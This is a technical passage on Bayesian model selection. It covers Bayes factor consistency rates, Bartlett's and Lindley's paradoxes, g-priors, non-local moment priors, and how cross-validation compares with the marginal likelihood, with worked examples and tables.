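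For a true ρ between 0 and 1, the log Bayes factor in favour of the correct model grows by (1−ρ)/(2(1+ρ)) per observation. This rate is 0.17 at ρ = 0.5 but only 0.0025 at ρ = 0.99, where reaching a Bayes factor of 20 would take on the order of a thousand observations. When both models are true, their theorem implies only that log B divided by n goes to zero. Dawid's expansion is more informative in this case, because the theorem leaves open whether log B grows like √n or doesn't grow at all.

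A Bayes factor can grow quickly even when neither model is true. Suppose the candidates are N(0.5,1) and N(−0.5,1), but the data come from N(0,1). The log Bayes factor is then a random walk, equal to √n·z after n observations, where z is a standard normal variable. With even prior odds and n = 10,000, one of the two models has a posterior probability above 99% in 96% of samples, although both are equally wrong.

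### Bartlett's paradox

As we saw in the first section, a wide enough prior makes the Bayes factor reject M1 on any data set. In the formula for the running example, this happens because the square root increases without limit as τ grows, while the exponential part can't fall below exp(−z²/2).

This is Bartlett's paradox. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) traces it to Maurice Bartlett's 1957 comment on a paper by Lindley and distinguishes it from Lindley's paradox. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) describes Lindley's version, in which z stays fixed while n grows. At z = 1.96, a conventional test gives a p-value of 5% for every n, but with τ = 1 the Bayes factor favours M0 by 1.5 to 1 at n = 100 and by 147 to 1 at n = 1,000,000.

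In the running example, the two paradoxes come from the same calculation. For a given z, the Bayes factor depends on n and τ only through nτ², so making the prior ten times wider has the same effect as making the sample 100 times larger. The names of the paradoxes vary. *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2015), for example, uses Lindley's name for the problem of infinite prior variance.

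*The Bayesian Way* (2025) stresses that the order of the limits matters. If τ goes to infinity first, the rule selects M0 on every data set. If τ stays fixed, the rule selects M1 whenever the sample mean is large enough. For any finite τ, the rule also remains consistent as the sample size grows. The table shows the disadvantage of a wide prior when θ = 0.5.

| τ | Overfitting error, n = 100 | Underfitting error, n = 100 | n needed to select M1 in half of samples |
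|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 0.22% | 11 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 2.5% | 33 |
| 100 | 0.020% | 10% | 53 |
| 1,000 | 0.0018% | 24% | 73 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 × 10^(−8) | 75% | 130 |

Making the prior a million times wider causes the rule to miss the effect in three quarters of samples of size n = 100. But the sample size needed to detect the effect half the time rises only from 11 to 130, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of τ. The overfitting error still falls like 1/√(n·log n), now divided by τ, and the underfitting error still has the exponent θ²/2.

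The delay can matter much more in practice when the effect is small. Each tenfold increase in τ raises the threshold for z² by 4.6, so reaching it takes about 4.6/θ² more measurements, which is 18 at θ = 0.5 and 460 at θ = 0.1.

*Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* argues that the result is paradoxical only to someone who thinks a diffuse prior represents a lack of knowledge. The table supports this, since a prior with τ = 1,000,000 gives θ a less than one in 10,000 chance of being between −100 and 100. That is a strong claim about θ, and a sample mean of 0.5 is evidence against it.

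### When the number of parameters grows

The opposite mistake is to let the prior become narrower as data accumulate. If τ is proportional to 1/√n, then nτ² is constant, and so is the threshold for z². The rule is then a fixed-level test, so it isn't consistent.

This can easily happen in linear regression, where Arnold Zellner's g-prior is a common choice. It centres the coefficients on zero and sets their variances to g times those of their least-squares estimates. The variances of the estimates shrink like 1/n, so if g is constant, the prior narrows as the sample grows. In the running example, g is nτ².

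*Consistency of Bayes factors for linear models* compares a regression on p variables with a model that has only an intercept, and lets p grow like n^b for b between 0 and 1. The Bayes factors in the comparison differ mainly in how they set g:

- Fixed g-prior: g = n.
- Zellner–Siow prior: a distribution for g whose scale is proportional to n.
- Intrinsic prior with a common noise variance: g = 2n/(p+1).
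- Intrinsic prior with separate noise variances: its Bayes factor behaves like an average over values of g above n/(p+2).
- Truncated prior: a distribution for g restricted to values above (n+1)/(p+1) − 1.

All five are consistent when b is below one. For a fixed number of regressors, they share the n^(−p/2) rate when the intercept-only model is true and an exponential rate when the regression model is true. Wang and Maruyama (2016), in *Consistency of Bayes factor for nonnested model selection*, explain that the rates agree because, with fixed dimension, BIC approximates all the usual choices in large samples.

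When p grows more slowly than n, the rate under the regression is still exponential, but the rate under the intercept-only model is no longer n^(−p/2). The useless regressors raise the maximised log likelihood by about p/2, which now grows with n, but the penalty grows faster. With g = n, n = 10,000 and p = 100, the log Bayes factor in favour of the intercept-only model is typically about 410. Evidence for the smaller model therefore accumulates at a slow, polynomial rate only when the number of extra parameters is fixed.

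Priors on g that ignore the sample size make the Bayes factor inconsistent. One of them, proposed by Cui and George in 2008, gives g the density (1+g)^(−2). In the running example, the resulting Bayes factor never favours M0 by more than 1.5 to one, and its overfitting error is 17% at every n. The Bayes factor for this prior is inconsistent because it stays bounded when the smaller model is true. The 2025 paper incorrectly states that it goes to infinity in that case.

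The paper also wrongly rejects a prior by Liang and colleagues that scales g by n, with density (1/(2n))·(1+g/n)^(−3/2). The proof assumes that, under the intercept-only model, the share of variance the regressors appear to explain shrinks like 1/n², but the mean of that share is p/(n−1). In the running example, the Bayes factor for this prior is at most exp(z²/2)/√n, which goes to zero when M0 is true. A weakness of the prior is that, with three or more useless regressors, its Bayes factor falls only like 1/n, no matter how many there are.

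The hardest case is b = 1, where n/p approaches a constant above one. All five Bayes factors remain consistent when the intercept-only model is true, but they can fail to select the regression model when that one is true. Let δ be the variance that the regressors explain, divided by the noise variance. The table gives the value of δ below which each Bayes factor eventually selects the intercept-only model.

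| Measurements per regressor | g = n | Zellner–Siow | Intrinsic, common variance | Intrinsic, separate variances | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | misses every δ | 1.41 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 10 | misses every δ | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 100 | misses every δ | 0.048 | 0.044 | 0.037 | 0.037 |

With g = n, the penalty is (p/2)·log n. If p is proportional to n, the penalty outgrows the log likelihood ratio, which is of order n, so the Bayes factor fails to detect even very strong regressions. BIC fails for the same reason. Smaller values of g reduce the penalty per regressor to a constant, which a strong enough signal can overcome.

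The entries for the Zellner–Siow and truncated priors differ from the paper's formulas, which give 1.72 and 1.06 at two measurements per regressor. Those formulas use approximations for large g, but the values of g that matter stay bounded when p is proportional to n. The difference affects the paper's recommendation of the intrinsic prior with separate variances, because by the exact exponents the truncated prior misses slightly fewer regressions, and noticeably fewer with only two measurements per regressor.

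Wang and Maruyama find a similar pattern for non-nested regressions, using a prior that also makes g of order n. Their Bayes factor is consistent if both models grow more slowly than n and remain a positive distance apart. If the larger model grows in proportion to n, the Bayes factor still identifies the smaller model when it is true, but it can fail to identify a true larger model when the signal is too weak.

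## How quickly any consistent rule can settle on the simpler model

With BIC or an ordinary Bayes factor, the probability of missing a fixed effect falls exponentially with n, while the probability of overfitting falls only slightly faster than 1/√n. Other rules can overfit much less often, but no consistent rule can make the probability of overfitting fall exponentially, because M1 contains distributions almost identical to M0.

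### Why the overfitting error can't fall exponentially

Suppose a rule wrongly selects M1 under N(0,1) with probability at most exp(−nε), for some ε > 0. Take a nonzero mean θ whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from M0, θ²/2, is below ε, and choose d between θ²/2 and ε. We can then bound the probability that the rule selects M1 when the data come from N(θ,1).

1. Under N(θ,1), the log likelihood ratio of N(θ,1) to N(0,1) averages θ²/2 per measurement. By the law of large numbers, its total is below nd with probability approaching one.
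2. On data sets where the total is below nd, the density under N(θ,1) is less than exp(nd) times the density under N(0,1). The probability under N(θ,1) that such a data set occurs and the rule selects M1 is therefore at most exp(nd)·exp(−nε), which goes to zero because d is smaller than ε.
3. The only other way to select M1 is on a data set where the total is nd or more, and the probability of those data sets also goes to zero.

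The rule therefore selects M0 almost every time when the true mean is θ, so it is not consistent. With ε = 0.01, it fails for every nonzero θ between −0.14 and 0.14.

This step from one distribution to another is called a change of measure, and it is also the core of Stein's lemma. The resulting bound can't be improved. The earlier rule that selects M1 only when the sample mean is outside ±0.1 has an overfitting exponent of 0.1²/2 = 0.005. The effects it misses are exactly those with θ²/2 below 0.005.

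A rule doesn't have to be consistent for this argument to apply. If it eventually selects M1 in at least 1% of samples for every nonzero θ, its overfitting error can't fall exponentially. *Testing the Order of a Model* (Chambaz, 2006) proves the theorem in this stronger form for independent data and any nested sequence of models.

### Markov chains, mixtures and forests

Choosing from a nested sequence of models is called order estimation. The order of a Markov chain is the number of previous values that affect the next one. A series of fair coin tosses has order zero. If each toss repeats the previous result with probability 55%, the order is one, but the divergence between the two processes is only 0.005 per toss. A rule that chose order one with probability exp(−0.01n) after n fair tosses would therefore fail to detect this dependence, no matter how long the series was.

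Finesso, Liu and Narayan (1996), in *The optimal error exponent for Markov order estimation*, studied underfitting, the opposite error. They looked for the estimator least likely to choose too low an order among those that keep the probability of choosing too high an order below a given level. They found the best possible exponent for underfitting and constructed consistent estimators that reach it, so consistency does not reduce that exponent. According to Chambaz, their paper also contains a version of the theorem on overfitting.

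*Optimal error exponents in hidden Markov models order estimation* (Gassiat and Boucheron, 2003) extended both results to the number of hidden states in a hidden Markov model. Any consistent estimator has an overfitting exponent of zero for most such models.

Chambaz's theorem also covers mixtures, where the order is the number of populations the data come from. A mixture of two normal populations with very close means is almost a single normal distribution, so the same argument applies. The penalised likelihood rules Chambaz studies do have positive underfitting exponents, and in exponential families one of them reaches the best possible value.

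Since underfitting errors fall exponentially and overfitting errors can't, overfitting eventually accounts for nearly all the mistakes. *Learning High-Dimensional Markov Forest Distributions* (Tan, Anandkumar and Willsky, 2010) shows this for forests, which are networks without loops whose links represent direct dependence between variables. The algorithm fits the best loop-free network that connects all the variables, then removes every link whose estimated strength is below a threshold that shrinks as n grows. Its total error falls faster than any power of n, and overfitting dominates it. The hardest case for the algorithm is a set of independent variables, where every link is a mistake. The easiest is a true network that already connects all the variables, because any additional link would create a loop.

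### How closely a rule can approach the limit

A rule that selects M1 when the sample mean is outside ±t, where t may depend on n, has an overfitting error of roughly exp(−nt²/2). BIC corresponds to t = √(log n / n), but the rule stays consistent even if t goes to zero much more slowly.

With t = 1/log n, for instance, the overfitting error is about exp(−n/(2(log n)²)), which falls almost exponentially in n. At n = 10,000 it is about 2 × 10^(−27), compared with 0.24% for BIC. But the rule needs about 485 million measurements to detect θ = 0.05 in half of all samples, while BIC needs about 3,200.

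Chambaz obtains similar rates for penalised likelihood in general. If the penalty grows like a power of n between ½ and 1, the overfitting error falls at least as fast as exp(−c·n^a), where a depends on the penalty and can be any power below one. This holds for the mixtures above and for regressions with normal noise. For M0 and M1 the error falls faster than this bound. A penalty of n^0.8 on the log likelihood gives an error of about exp(−n^0.8), while the bound guarantees only exp(−c·n^0.6).

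Under stronger conditions, Chambaz shows that a penalty only slightly heavier than BIC's makes the overfitting error shrink faster than any power of 1/n. For M0 and M1, we could raise the threshold for z² from log n to (log n)^1.1. In practice this changes little, since the overfitting error at n = 10,000 falls only from 0.24% to 0.07%. The error doesn't fall below 1/n until n has more than 400 digits.

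The probabilities of both kinds of error can fall exponentially if there is a gap between the models. In *Exponential inequalities for empirical unbounded context trees*, Galves and Leonardi (2007) study chains in which the number of relevant past symbols depends on the past. Their algorithm ignores an additional past symbol if including it changes the estimated probabilities of the next symbol by no more than a fixed threshold. If the algorithm looks back only to a fixed depth and the threshold is below the smallest real difference, the probability of any error falls exponentially.

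This doesn't contradict the theorem, because no single threshold is small enough for every chain. In the running example, we could create a gap by allowing only effects of at least 0.5 in either direction under M1. If we then selected M1 when the sample mean was outside ±0.25, both error probabilities would shrink exponentially, with an exponent of at least 0.031. But we would have to know in advance that smaller effects are impossible, or be willing to treat them as zero.

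### Priors that vanish at the null value

Changing the prior can also give a Bayes factor a much faster rate under M0. Johnson and Rossell (2010), in *On the use of non‐local prior densities in Bayesian hypothesis tests*, point out that many priors for the alternative give substantial probability to parameter values consistent with the null hypothesis. They argue that tests using these priors often can't provide strong evidence for a true null, even with moderately large samples. They propose non-local priors instead, whose density is zero at the null value. Priors whose density is positive there, such as N(0,1), are called local.

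A moment prior is a local prior multiplied by an even power of the distance from the null value. In the running example, we can multiply the N(0,1) density by θ². The result already integrates to one, because θ² has mean one under N(0,1).

To find the new Bayes factor, we use an identity that Consonni, Forster and La Rocca (2013), in *The Whetstone and the Alum Block*, give for moment priors in general. The Bayes factor for M1 with the moment prior is the ordinary one, B, times the posterior mean of θ² divided by its prior mean. Both means are computed with the local prior. Under N(0,1), the prior mean is one, and the posterior of θ is normal with mean √n·z/(n+1) and variance 1/(n+1). The posterior mean of θ² is the variance plus the squared mean:

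1/(n+1) + n·z²/(n+1)² = (1/(n+1)) · (1 + z²·n/(n+1)).

Multiplying this by B gives

(n+1)^(−3/2) · (1 + z²·n/(n+1)) · exp( (z²/2) · n/(n+1) ).

If M0 is true, z has the same distribution at every n, so the Bayes factor under the moment prior shrinks like n^(−3/2) instead of n^(−1/2). If the true mean is a nonzero θ, the posterior mean of θ² approaches θ², so the moment prior eventually multiplies the ordinary Bayes factor by about θ². This leaves the exponential rate unchanged but reduces the Bayes factor for M1 by a constant factor when the effect is small. The reduction is fourfold at θ = 0.5 and 100-fold at θ = 0.1, and offsetting it takes about 11 and 920 more measurements, respectively.

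The extra speed comes from the factor θ², which reduces the prior probability that θ lies within about 1/√n of zero from order n^(−1/2) to order n^(−3/2). Consonni and colleagues prove that multiplying the prior by the 2h-th power of the distance from zero gives the rate n^(−h−p/2) for p extra parameters.

An inverse-moment prior vanishes faster near zero than any power of θ. A simple one makes 1/θ normal with mean zero, so that the density of θ is proportional to exp(−a/θ²)/θ². For a sample mean of exactly zero, the Bayes factor for M1 is then

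exp(−√(2an)).

The prior penalises small effects by a/θ², and the likelihood penalises large ones by nθ²/2. The exponent is the minimum of their sum, √(2an), which occurs at θ² = √(2a/n). Replacing a/θ² with a/θ⁴ would change √n to n^(2/3), and higher powers bring the rate closer to exponential. These priors still give positive density to every nonzero θ, so the Bayes factor remains consistent, and its overfitting error can never fall at a fully exponential rate.

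The table compares three priors that each put half their probability between −0.67 and 0.67. The ordinary prior is N(0,1). To match its spread, the moment prior uses a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.44 instead of 1, and the inverse-moment prior has a = 0.103.

| Prior | Overfitting, n = 100 | Overfitting, n = 1,000 | Overfitting, n = 10,000 | Underfitting, θ = 0.5, n = 100 | Underfitting, θ = 0.1, n = 1,000 |
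|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.1% | 0.85% | 0.24% | 0.22% | 30% |
| Moment | 1.8% | 0.096% | 0.0039% | 0.42% | 56% |
| Inverse-moment | 2.9% | 0.045% | 2 × 10^(−9) | 0.25% | 64% |

The inverse-moment prior has the fastest rate, but at n = 100 it overfits more often than the moment prior. At n = 1,000, both are much more likely than the ordinary prior to miss an effect of 0.1. Detecting that effect in half of all samples takes about 650 measurements with the ordinary prior, 1,120 with the moment prior and 1,460 with the inverse-moment prior.

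The gain is larger if we want strong evidence for M0 and not just the right selection. When M0 is true, half of all samples reach a Bayes factor of 20 in its favour with about 50 measurements under this moment prior, compared with 630 under N(0,1). A Bayes factor of 150 takes about 210 measurements instead of 35,000.

### Recent results for standard tests

*Bayes Factors Based on Test Statistics and Non-Local Moment Prior Densities* (Datta, Shudde and Johnson, 2023) derives formulas for z, t, chi-squared and F tests, using moment priors of any order. Its formula for the z test with a squared distance agrees with the one above. If the prior contains the 2r-th power of the effect, the rate under the null hypothesis is typically n^(−r−1/2) for z and t tests.

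They also consider letting r grow while the prior's peaks stay at a hypothesised effect size. The prior then concentrates around that effect, and in a one-sided test the Bayes factor approaches the likelihood ratio of two fixed distributions. The overfitting error would fall exponentially, but the limiting rule would select M0 for any true effect smaller than half the hypothesised one. This is therefore another case in which a rule achieves an exponential rate by giving up consistency.

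*On Bayes factor functions* extends this work to inverse-moment priors. A Bayes factor function shows how the Bayes factor changes with the effect size at which the prior peaks, so the analyst doesn't have to commit to one prior. For z = 1 and n = 100, for example, priors that peak at effects above 0.32 give a Bayes factor of at least about 20 in favour of the null hypothesis. The paper proves that, with these priors, the Bayes factor for a false alternative falls like exp(−c√n) in z and t tests. It gives the same rate for chi-squared and F tests with a related prior.

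The paper also warns that asymptotic rates can mislead in finite samples, and compares priors by the average posterior probability they give the true model. For t tests, non-local priors do considerably better than local ones when the priors are wide relative to the sampling error, but none gives convincing evidence when the priors are narrow.

This comparison favors non-local priors. When the alternative is true, the effects are drawn from the prior being evaluated, and a non-local prior rarely generates the small effects that are hard to detect with it. The table above does not have this bias because all three priors were tested on the same effects.

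*An Objective Non-Local Prior for Skew-Symmetric Models* (Rubio, 2026) applies non-local priors to testing for skewness. A shape parameter λ controls the skewness, and the distribution is symmetric when λ = 0. Rubio gives rates of n^(−1/2) for a local prior, n^(−3/2) for a moment prior and n^(−5/2) for a prior that vanishes like λ⁴.

The derivation approximates the log likelihood by a quadratic in all the parameters. That isn't possible at λ = 0 in Rubio's main example, which compares normal and skew-normal distributions with unknown location and scale. A small λ mostly changes the mean and variance, which the normal model can match. The remaining skewness is of order λ³, so the divergence from the closest normal distribution is of order λ⁶. Values of λ up to about n^(−1/6), instead of n^(−1/2), therefore fit as well as λ = 0. This slows the three rates to n^(−1/6), n^(−1/2) and n^(−5/6).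 The published rates can still hold for other skewed families, such as the skew-logistic.

Rubio's simulations used 1,000 samples at each of four sample sizes from 50 to 500. The two non-local priors gave the skew-normal model less support than the local prior did when the data were normal, but also when λ was 1. At λ = 2.5, a clear departure from normality, they remained competitive with the local prior. The result for λ = 1 is unsurprising because that skew-normal distribution diverges from the closest normal by only about 0.0016 per measurement, so 100 measurements contain almost no evidence of skewness.

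A faster rate also doesn't guarantee more support for the simpler model in a particular sample. For the body mass index of 100 female athletes, the posterior probability of the skew-normal model was 52% with the local prior and 73% with the moment prior. After Rubio removed one outlier, these probabilities fell to 23% and 25%.

### Belief or speed?

The main drawback of a non-local prior is that it can give strong evidence against a small but real effect. Suppose that θ = 0.1, n = 200 and z equals its expected value of 1.41. The Bayes factor favours M0 by about 5 to 1 under the ordinary N(0,1) prior, but by 32 to 1 under the moment prior in the table. The second result is strong evidence for the wrong model on Kass and Raftery's scale, although more data would eventually reverse it.

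Consonni and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for a true alternative accumulates more slowly under moment priors, and they propose a procedure that reduces this slowdown without eliminating it. They imagine small samples drawn from the null model, update the moment prior on each one, and average the resulting posteriors. This moves probability towards the null value while keeping the density there at zero. For testing a single proportion, they recommend imaginary samples of eight observations. In small samples, the resulting evidence is similar to that from a uniform prior, but evidence for a true null still grows at the moment prior's faster rate.

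A more basic objection is that a prior should describe what we believe about θ, and wanting a faster rate is no reason to believe that small effects are unlikely. Judith Rousseau and Christian Robert proposed keeping the local prior and putting the distance from the null value into the loss function instead. The loss would then be greater for missing a large effect than for missing a small one.

Consonni and colleagues reply that the two approaches lead to the same decisions. In the running example, we could keep the N(0,1) prior and assign a loss of θ² to missing an effect of size θ and a loss of one to selecting M1 when M0 is true. M1 then has the lower expected loss exactly when B times the posterior mean of θ² exceeds one, which is also the condition for the moment prior to select M1. They conclude that decision theory supports moment priors.

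This is a good defence of the selections, but not of the probabilities. At n = 200 and z = 1.41, the N(0,1) prior gives M1 a posterior probability of 16%, while multiplying that prior by θ² reduces the posterior probability to 0.3%. Someone who believes the local prior but cares little about small effects should express that preference in the loss function and report 16%.

Non-local priors can also be defended as statements of belief. Consonni and colleagues argue that these priors make the user think about how far apart the models are, and mention that social scientists often treat standardised effects below 0.2 as unimportant. If "M1 is true" means that the effect is large enough to matter, a low prior density near zero is reasonable. Rubio reaches a similar prior without aiming for speed, by putting a uniform prior on a measure of how much λ changes the shape of the distribution. Small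 values of λ barely change the shape, so they receive little probability.

These arguments are convincing when a tiny effect is practically the same as none. They are much weaker when M0 is a precise scientific claim, such as that a particle has no electric charge, because even a tiny effect would show that M0 is false.

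## Log scores from cross-validation and from plug-in forecasts

The log score gives the Bayes factor when each model forecasts every observation from the earlier ones and averages its forecasts over the posterior. With other forecasting methods, selection by log score converges on the true model at different speeds, and with some it never converges.

### Forecasting each observation from all the others

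Leave-one-out cross-validation forecasts each observation from the other n−1 and selects the model with the lower total log score. For the measurements 1, 2 and 0, M1 with the prior N(0,1) forecasts each one from the other two. Its total score is 0.610 lower than M0's, compared with 0.432 lower when it forecast the measurements in sequence.

A simpler version of M1 forecasts N(m,1), where m is the mean of the other measurements. Each measurement is n/(n−1) times as far from m as from the mean of the whole sample. Adding up the squared distances shows that M1 scores better when

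z² > (2 + 1/(n−1)) · s²,

where s² is the sample variance. As n grows, s² approaches 1 and the threshold approaches 2, the same as AIC's. The overfitting error is 15.9% at n = 100 and tends to 15.7%, so leave-one-out cross-validation isn't consistent. Averaging over the posterior leads to the same limit.

When M0 is true, more data doesn't help cross-validation select it, because neither M0's expected advantage nor the noise grows with n. The estimated mean is off by about 1/√n, which lowers M1's expected log score by 1/(2n) per forecast, or ½ over all n forecasts. The total score difference has a standard deviation of about 0.71 at every n. When the forecasts are made in sequence, however, M1's expected loss on observation t is about 1/(2t), and these losses add up to about ½·log n.

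Variable selection has the same problem. The lasso is a regression method that sets some coefficients exactly to zero by penalising their total absolute size. Analysts often choose the penalty by K-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into K groups and forecasts each group from the rest. *Asymptotic Theory of K-fold Cross-validation in Lasso and the validity of Bootstrap* (2025) proves that, with a penalty chosen this way, the estimated coefficients converge to the true ones but the lasso doesn't select variables consistently.

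### A run of successes

Suppose we observe n successes in a row. One model is a law under which success is certain. The other has an unknown success rate with a uniform prior, so after k successes it gives the next success a probability of (k+1)/(k+2). Its marginal likelihood is

½ · ⅔ · ¾ · … · n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1).

The law gives the data probability one, so the Bayes factor in its favour is n+1.

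In leave-one-out cross-validation, the second model uses the other n−1 successes to forecast each one, giving it probability n/(n+1). Its total log score is worse than the law's by n·log(1 + 1/n), which tends to 1 as n grows. Exponentiating this difference gives a ratio that can be compared with a Bayes factor, but the ratio never exceeds e, about 2.72.

| Successes | Bayes factor for the law | Leave-one-out ratio for the law |
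|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 11 | 2.59 |
| 100 | 101 | 2.70 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 2.72 |

Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018) used this as the first of three examples against the method in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*. They show that the limit depends on the prior, with the score difference tending to b under a Beta(a,b) prior on the success rate. Under the common Beta(½,½) prior, the ratio is 2 after one success and then falls towards 1.65, so further successes weaken the support for the law.

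The bounded ratio doesn't cause any selection errors in this example. The two criteria assign different strengths to the evidence but always select the same model. If the law is true, every observation is a success, and both criteria select the law every time. If the law is false, both reject it as soon as a failure occurs, so with a true success rate of θ, both have an underfitting error of θⁿ after n observations.

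Gronau and Wagenmakers' third example compares M0 with M1, where the selections do differ. They show that for a sample with mean exactly zero and variance exactly one, the ratio in favour of M0 again tends to e under every normal prior centred on zero. A sample mean of zero is the best possible result for M0. In large samples from M0, the median ratio is only about 2.2, and the ratio favours M1 in 15.7% of samples.

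They note that this happens because a shared training set helps the complex model more. The other n−1 observations don't change M0's forecasts, but fitting M1 to them brings its forecasts close to M0's.

### Estimating accuracy or finding the truth

Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, replied that the method estimates how well a model will forecast new data. They recommend it mainly for cases where no candidate is true, and advise against automatically selecting the model with the better score. If M0 is true, M1's forecasts converge to M0's, so Vehtari and colleagues see little difference between reporting M0 and reporting M1 with θ close to zero. They typically prefer the larger of two models that forecast about equally well, because it is less likely to understate uncertainty.

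This is a good answer for someone who only needs forecasts. If M0 is true, n = 100 and z = 2, choosing M1 makes the expected log score of a new observation worse by only 0.02. The answer is less helpful to a scientist who wants to know whether an effect exists.

When M0 is true, leave-one-out cross-validation is a flawed guide even to forecasting, because it favours M1 most strongly in the samples where M1 will forecast worst. M1's real advantage over M0 on n new observations is −z²/2, while cross-validation estimates it as about z²/2 − 1. Both average −½, but as z² grows, the real advantage falls and the estimate rises.

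This is compatible with *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026), which proves that, under reasonable conditions, leave-one-out has the smallest variance of any K-fold scheme when estimating one model's performance. At n = 100, M0's total log score has a standard deviation of about 7, but M1's score shares nearly all of this variation. Estimates that are accurate for each model can still be too noisy to detect an expected difference of ½ between them.

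Vehtari and colleagues also recommend accounting for the uncertainty of the score difference. For M0 and M1, the estimated standard error of this difference is about |z| in large samples. Suppose we select a model only if it leads by more than two standard errors. When M0 is true, we select M1 in fewer than one in 100,000 samples, M0 in about 35%, and neither in about 65%. This rule nearly eliminates overfitting, but the share of undecided samples doesn't shrink as n grows. *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* (Vehtari, 2025) lists very similar forecasts, wrong models and small data sets as situations that can affect the calibration of such uncertainty estimates.

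Vehtari and colleagues prefer to weight models by stacking, which mixes the models' forecasts in the proportions that give the best leave-one-out log score. For the run of successes, stacking gives the law a weight of one at every n. They concede that this may look suspicious, because a success rate just below one would usually produce the same data. With a true rate of 99%, for example, ten observations are all successes 90% of the time.

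They don't claim that stacking is consistent in general, and it isn't for M0 and M1. In large samples, stacking gives M1 a weight of 1 − 1/z² when |z| is above one, and zero otherwise. If M0 is true, M1 therefore receives some weight in 32% of samples, however large they are. M1 receives more than half the weight when z² exceeds 2, which is also when AIC selects M1.

Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019) say in their rejoinder, *More Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, that mathematical psychologists nearly always want to understand a phenomenon, and value forecasts as a means to that end. They also reject the argument that model probabilities make no sense when every model is wrong. That argument would also rule out assigning probabilities to parameter values within a wrong model, which Bayesian cross-validation does whenever it averages over a posterior. Their reply defends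 the use of model probabilities, but doesn't show that they are the best guide to forecasting.

The rejoinder also describes a commentary by Shiffrin and Chandramouli, who avoid the inconsistency by comparing models that don't overlap. Their null hypothesis is an interval of small effects, and the alternative excludes that interval. M1 can then no longer match M0 by having an estimate close to zero.

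### How much data to hold out

In 1993 the statistician Jun Shao showed that cross-validation can select linear models consistently if the share of data held out for testing approaches one. This works because estimating an unnecessary parameter adds more prediction error when the training set is small, and a large test set measures that added error accurately.

In the running example, we can calculate the effect exactly. Suppose M1 forecasts with the mean of k training observations, and we average the scores over every possible choice of those k. M1 then wins when

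z² > (1 + n/k) · s².

With k = n−1, this is the leave-one-out rule. The table gives large-sample results for other choices.

| Share held out | Threshold for z² | Overfitting error | n needed to detect θ = 0.5 in half of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One observation | 2 | 15.7% | 9 |
| 10% | 2.11 | 14.6% | 9 |
| 50% | 3 | 8.3% | 12 |
| 80% | 6 | 1.4% | 24 |
| 90% | 11 | 0.09% | 44 |

If we train on a fixed share of the data, the probability of overfitting does not vanish as n grows. For consistency, n/k must grow without bound, where k is the number of training observations. This is Shao's condition. The training size k must also grow, so that the threshold stays small compared with n. To match BIC's threshold, we would train on about 28 observations out of 100, or 1,220 out of 10,000.

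Inconsistency isn't always a practical problem. Holding out 90% of the data gives a lower overfitting error than BIC until n is about 60,000, although it misses more real effects.

Using only one random split is much less reliable. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, uses this same comparison, zero against the sample mean, to show that the ratio of test data to training data must go to infinity. With a single split, the overfitting error is

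½ − (1/π) · arctan( ½·√(test size / training size) ).

A single even split gives an error of 35%, compared with 8.3% when we average over all even splits. If we train on only √n observations, the rule is consistent but much slower than BIC. Its error is 6.3% at n = 10,000 and 2.0% at n = 1,000,000.

Shao's condition applies when both models are correct and have a fixed number of parameters, so their squared estimation errors shrink like 1/n. Yang (2007) showed that the training and test sets can be of similar size if at least one method's error shrinks more slowly than this, as it usually does for flexible curve-fitting methods. Lei explains that if the worse method's squared error shrinks like n^(−a), with a below one, a test set that grows faster than n^a is enough, so a fixed share of the data is sufficient.

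Lei also describes a procedure that keeps ordinary K-fold cross-validation. It finds all the models whose scores are statistically indistinguishable from the best, then selects the simplest of them. This can be consistent for choosing variables in linear regression, where picking the model with the lowest K-fold score is not.

### The marginal likelihood as cross-validation

Fong and Holmes connect the two approaches with an exact identity. Each p from 1 to n has an average log score per observation, computed over every way of holding out p observations and forecasting them from the other n−p. These n averages sum to minus the log marginal likelihood.

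The run of successes shows how the Bayes factor differs from leave-one-out. When the uniform-prior model forecasts the next success from k earlier ones, its log loss is log((k+2)/(k+1)). The log Bayes factor sums these losses over training sizes from k = 0 to n−1, which gives log(n+1). Leave-one-out takes only the smallest loss, at k = n−1, and multiplies it by n. At n = 100, the log Bayes factor is 4.62, and more than half of this comes from forecasts based on fewer than ten observations.

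Those early forecasts depend heavily on the prior, so Fong and Holmes question whether they should count so much and suggest training on part of the data before scoring begins. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) also calls it a bit odd to use validation sets as large as the whole data set.

They tested this on 100 observations from a straight line with slope 0.5, comparing a constant, a line and a quadratic. With a prior variance of 10,000 on the slope and quadratic coefficients, the constant had the highest marginal likelihood, although the line was the true model. After preparatory training on 10% of the data, the line scored best under all three priors they tried. But its lead over the quadratic shrank as they used more data for preparation. With a prior variance of 1, the lead was 1.13 after training on 10%, 0.38 after 50% and 0.16 after 90%.

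The choice of preparatory sample also determines whether the rule is consistent. For M0 and M1, if f is the share used for preparation, the threshold for z² in large samples is

1 + log(1/f)/(1−f).

Two of the defaults Fong and Holmes suggest fix f at 10% or 50%, and the overfitting error then stays at 5.9% or 12.2%, respectively. Their other default limits preparation to ten observations per parameter. The threshold then grows like log n, which restores consistency, and the overfitting error is 0.49% at n = 10,000.

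### Plugging in an estimate

A plug-in forecast uses a single estimate of θ instead of averaging over the posterior. We can still make the forecasts in sequence, so that each estimate depends only on earlier data. Lei describes an online form of cross-validation that works this way and can be consistent, even though it resembles the leave-one-out method.

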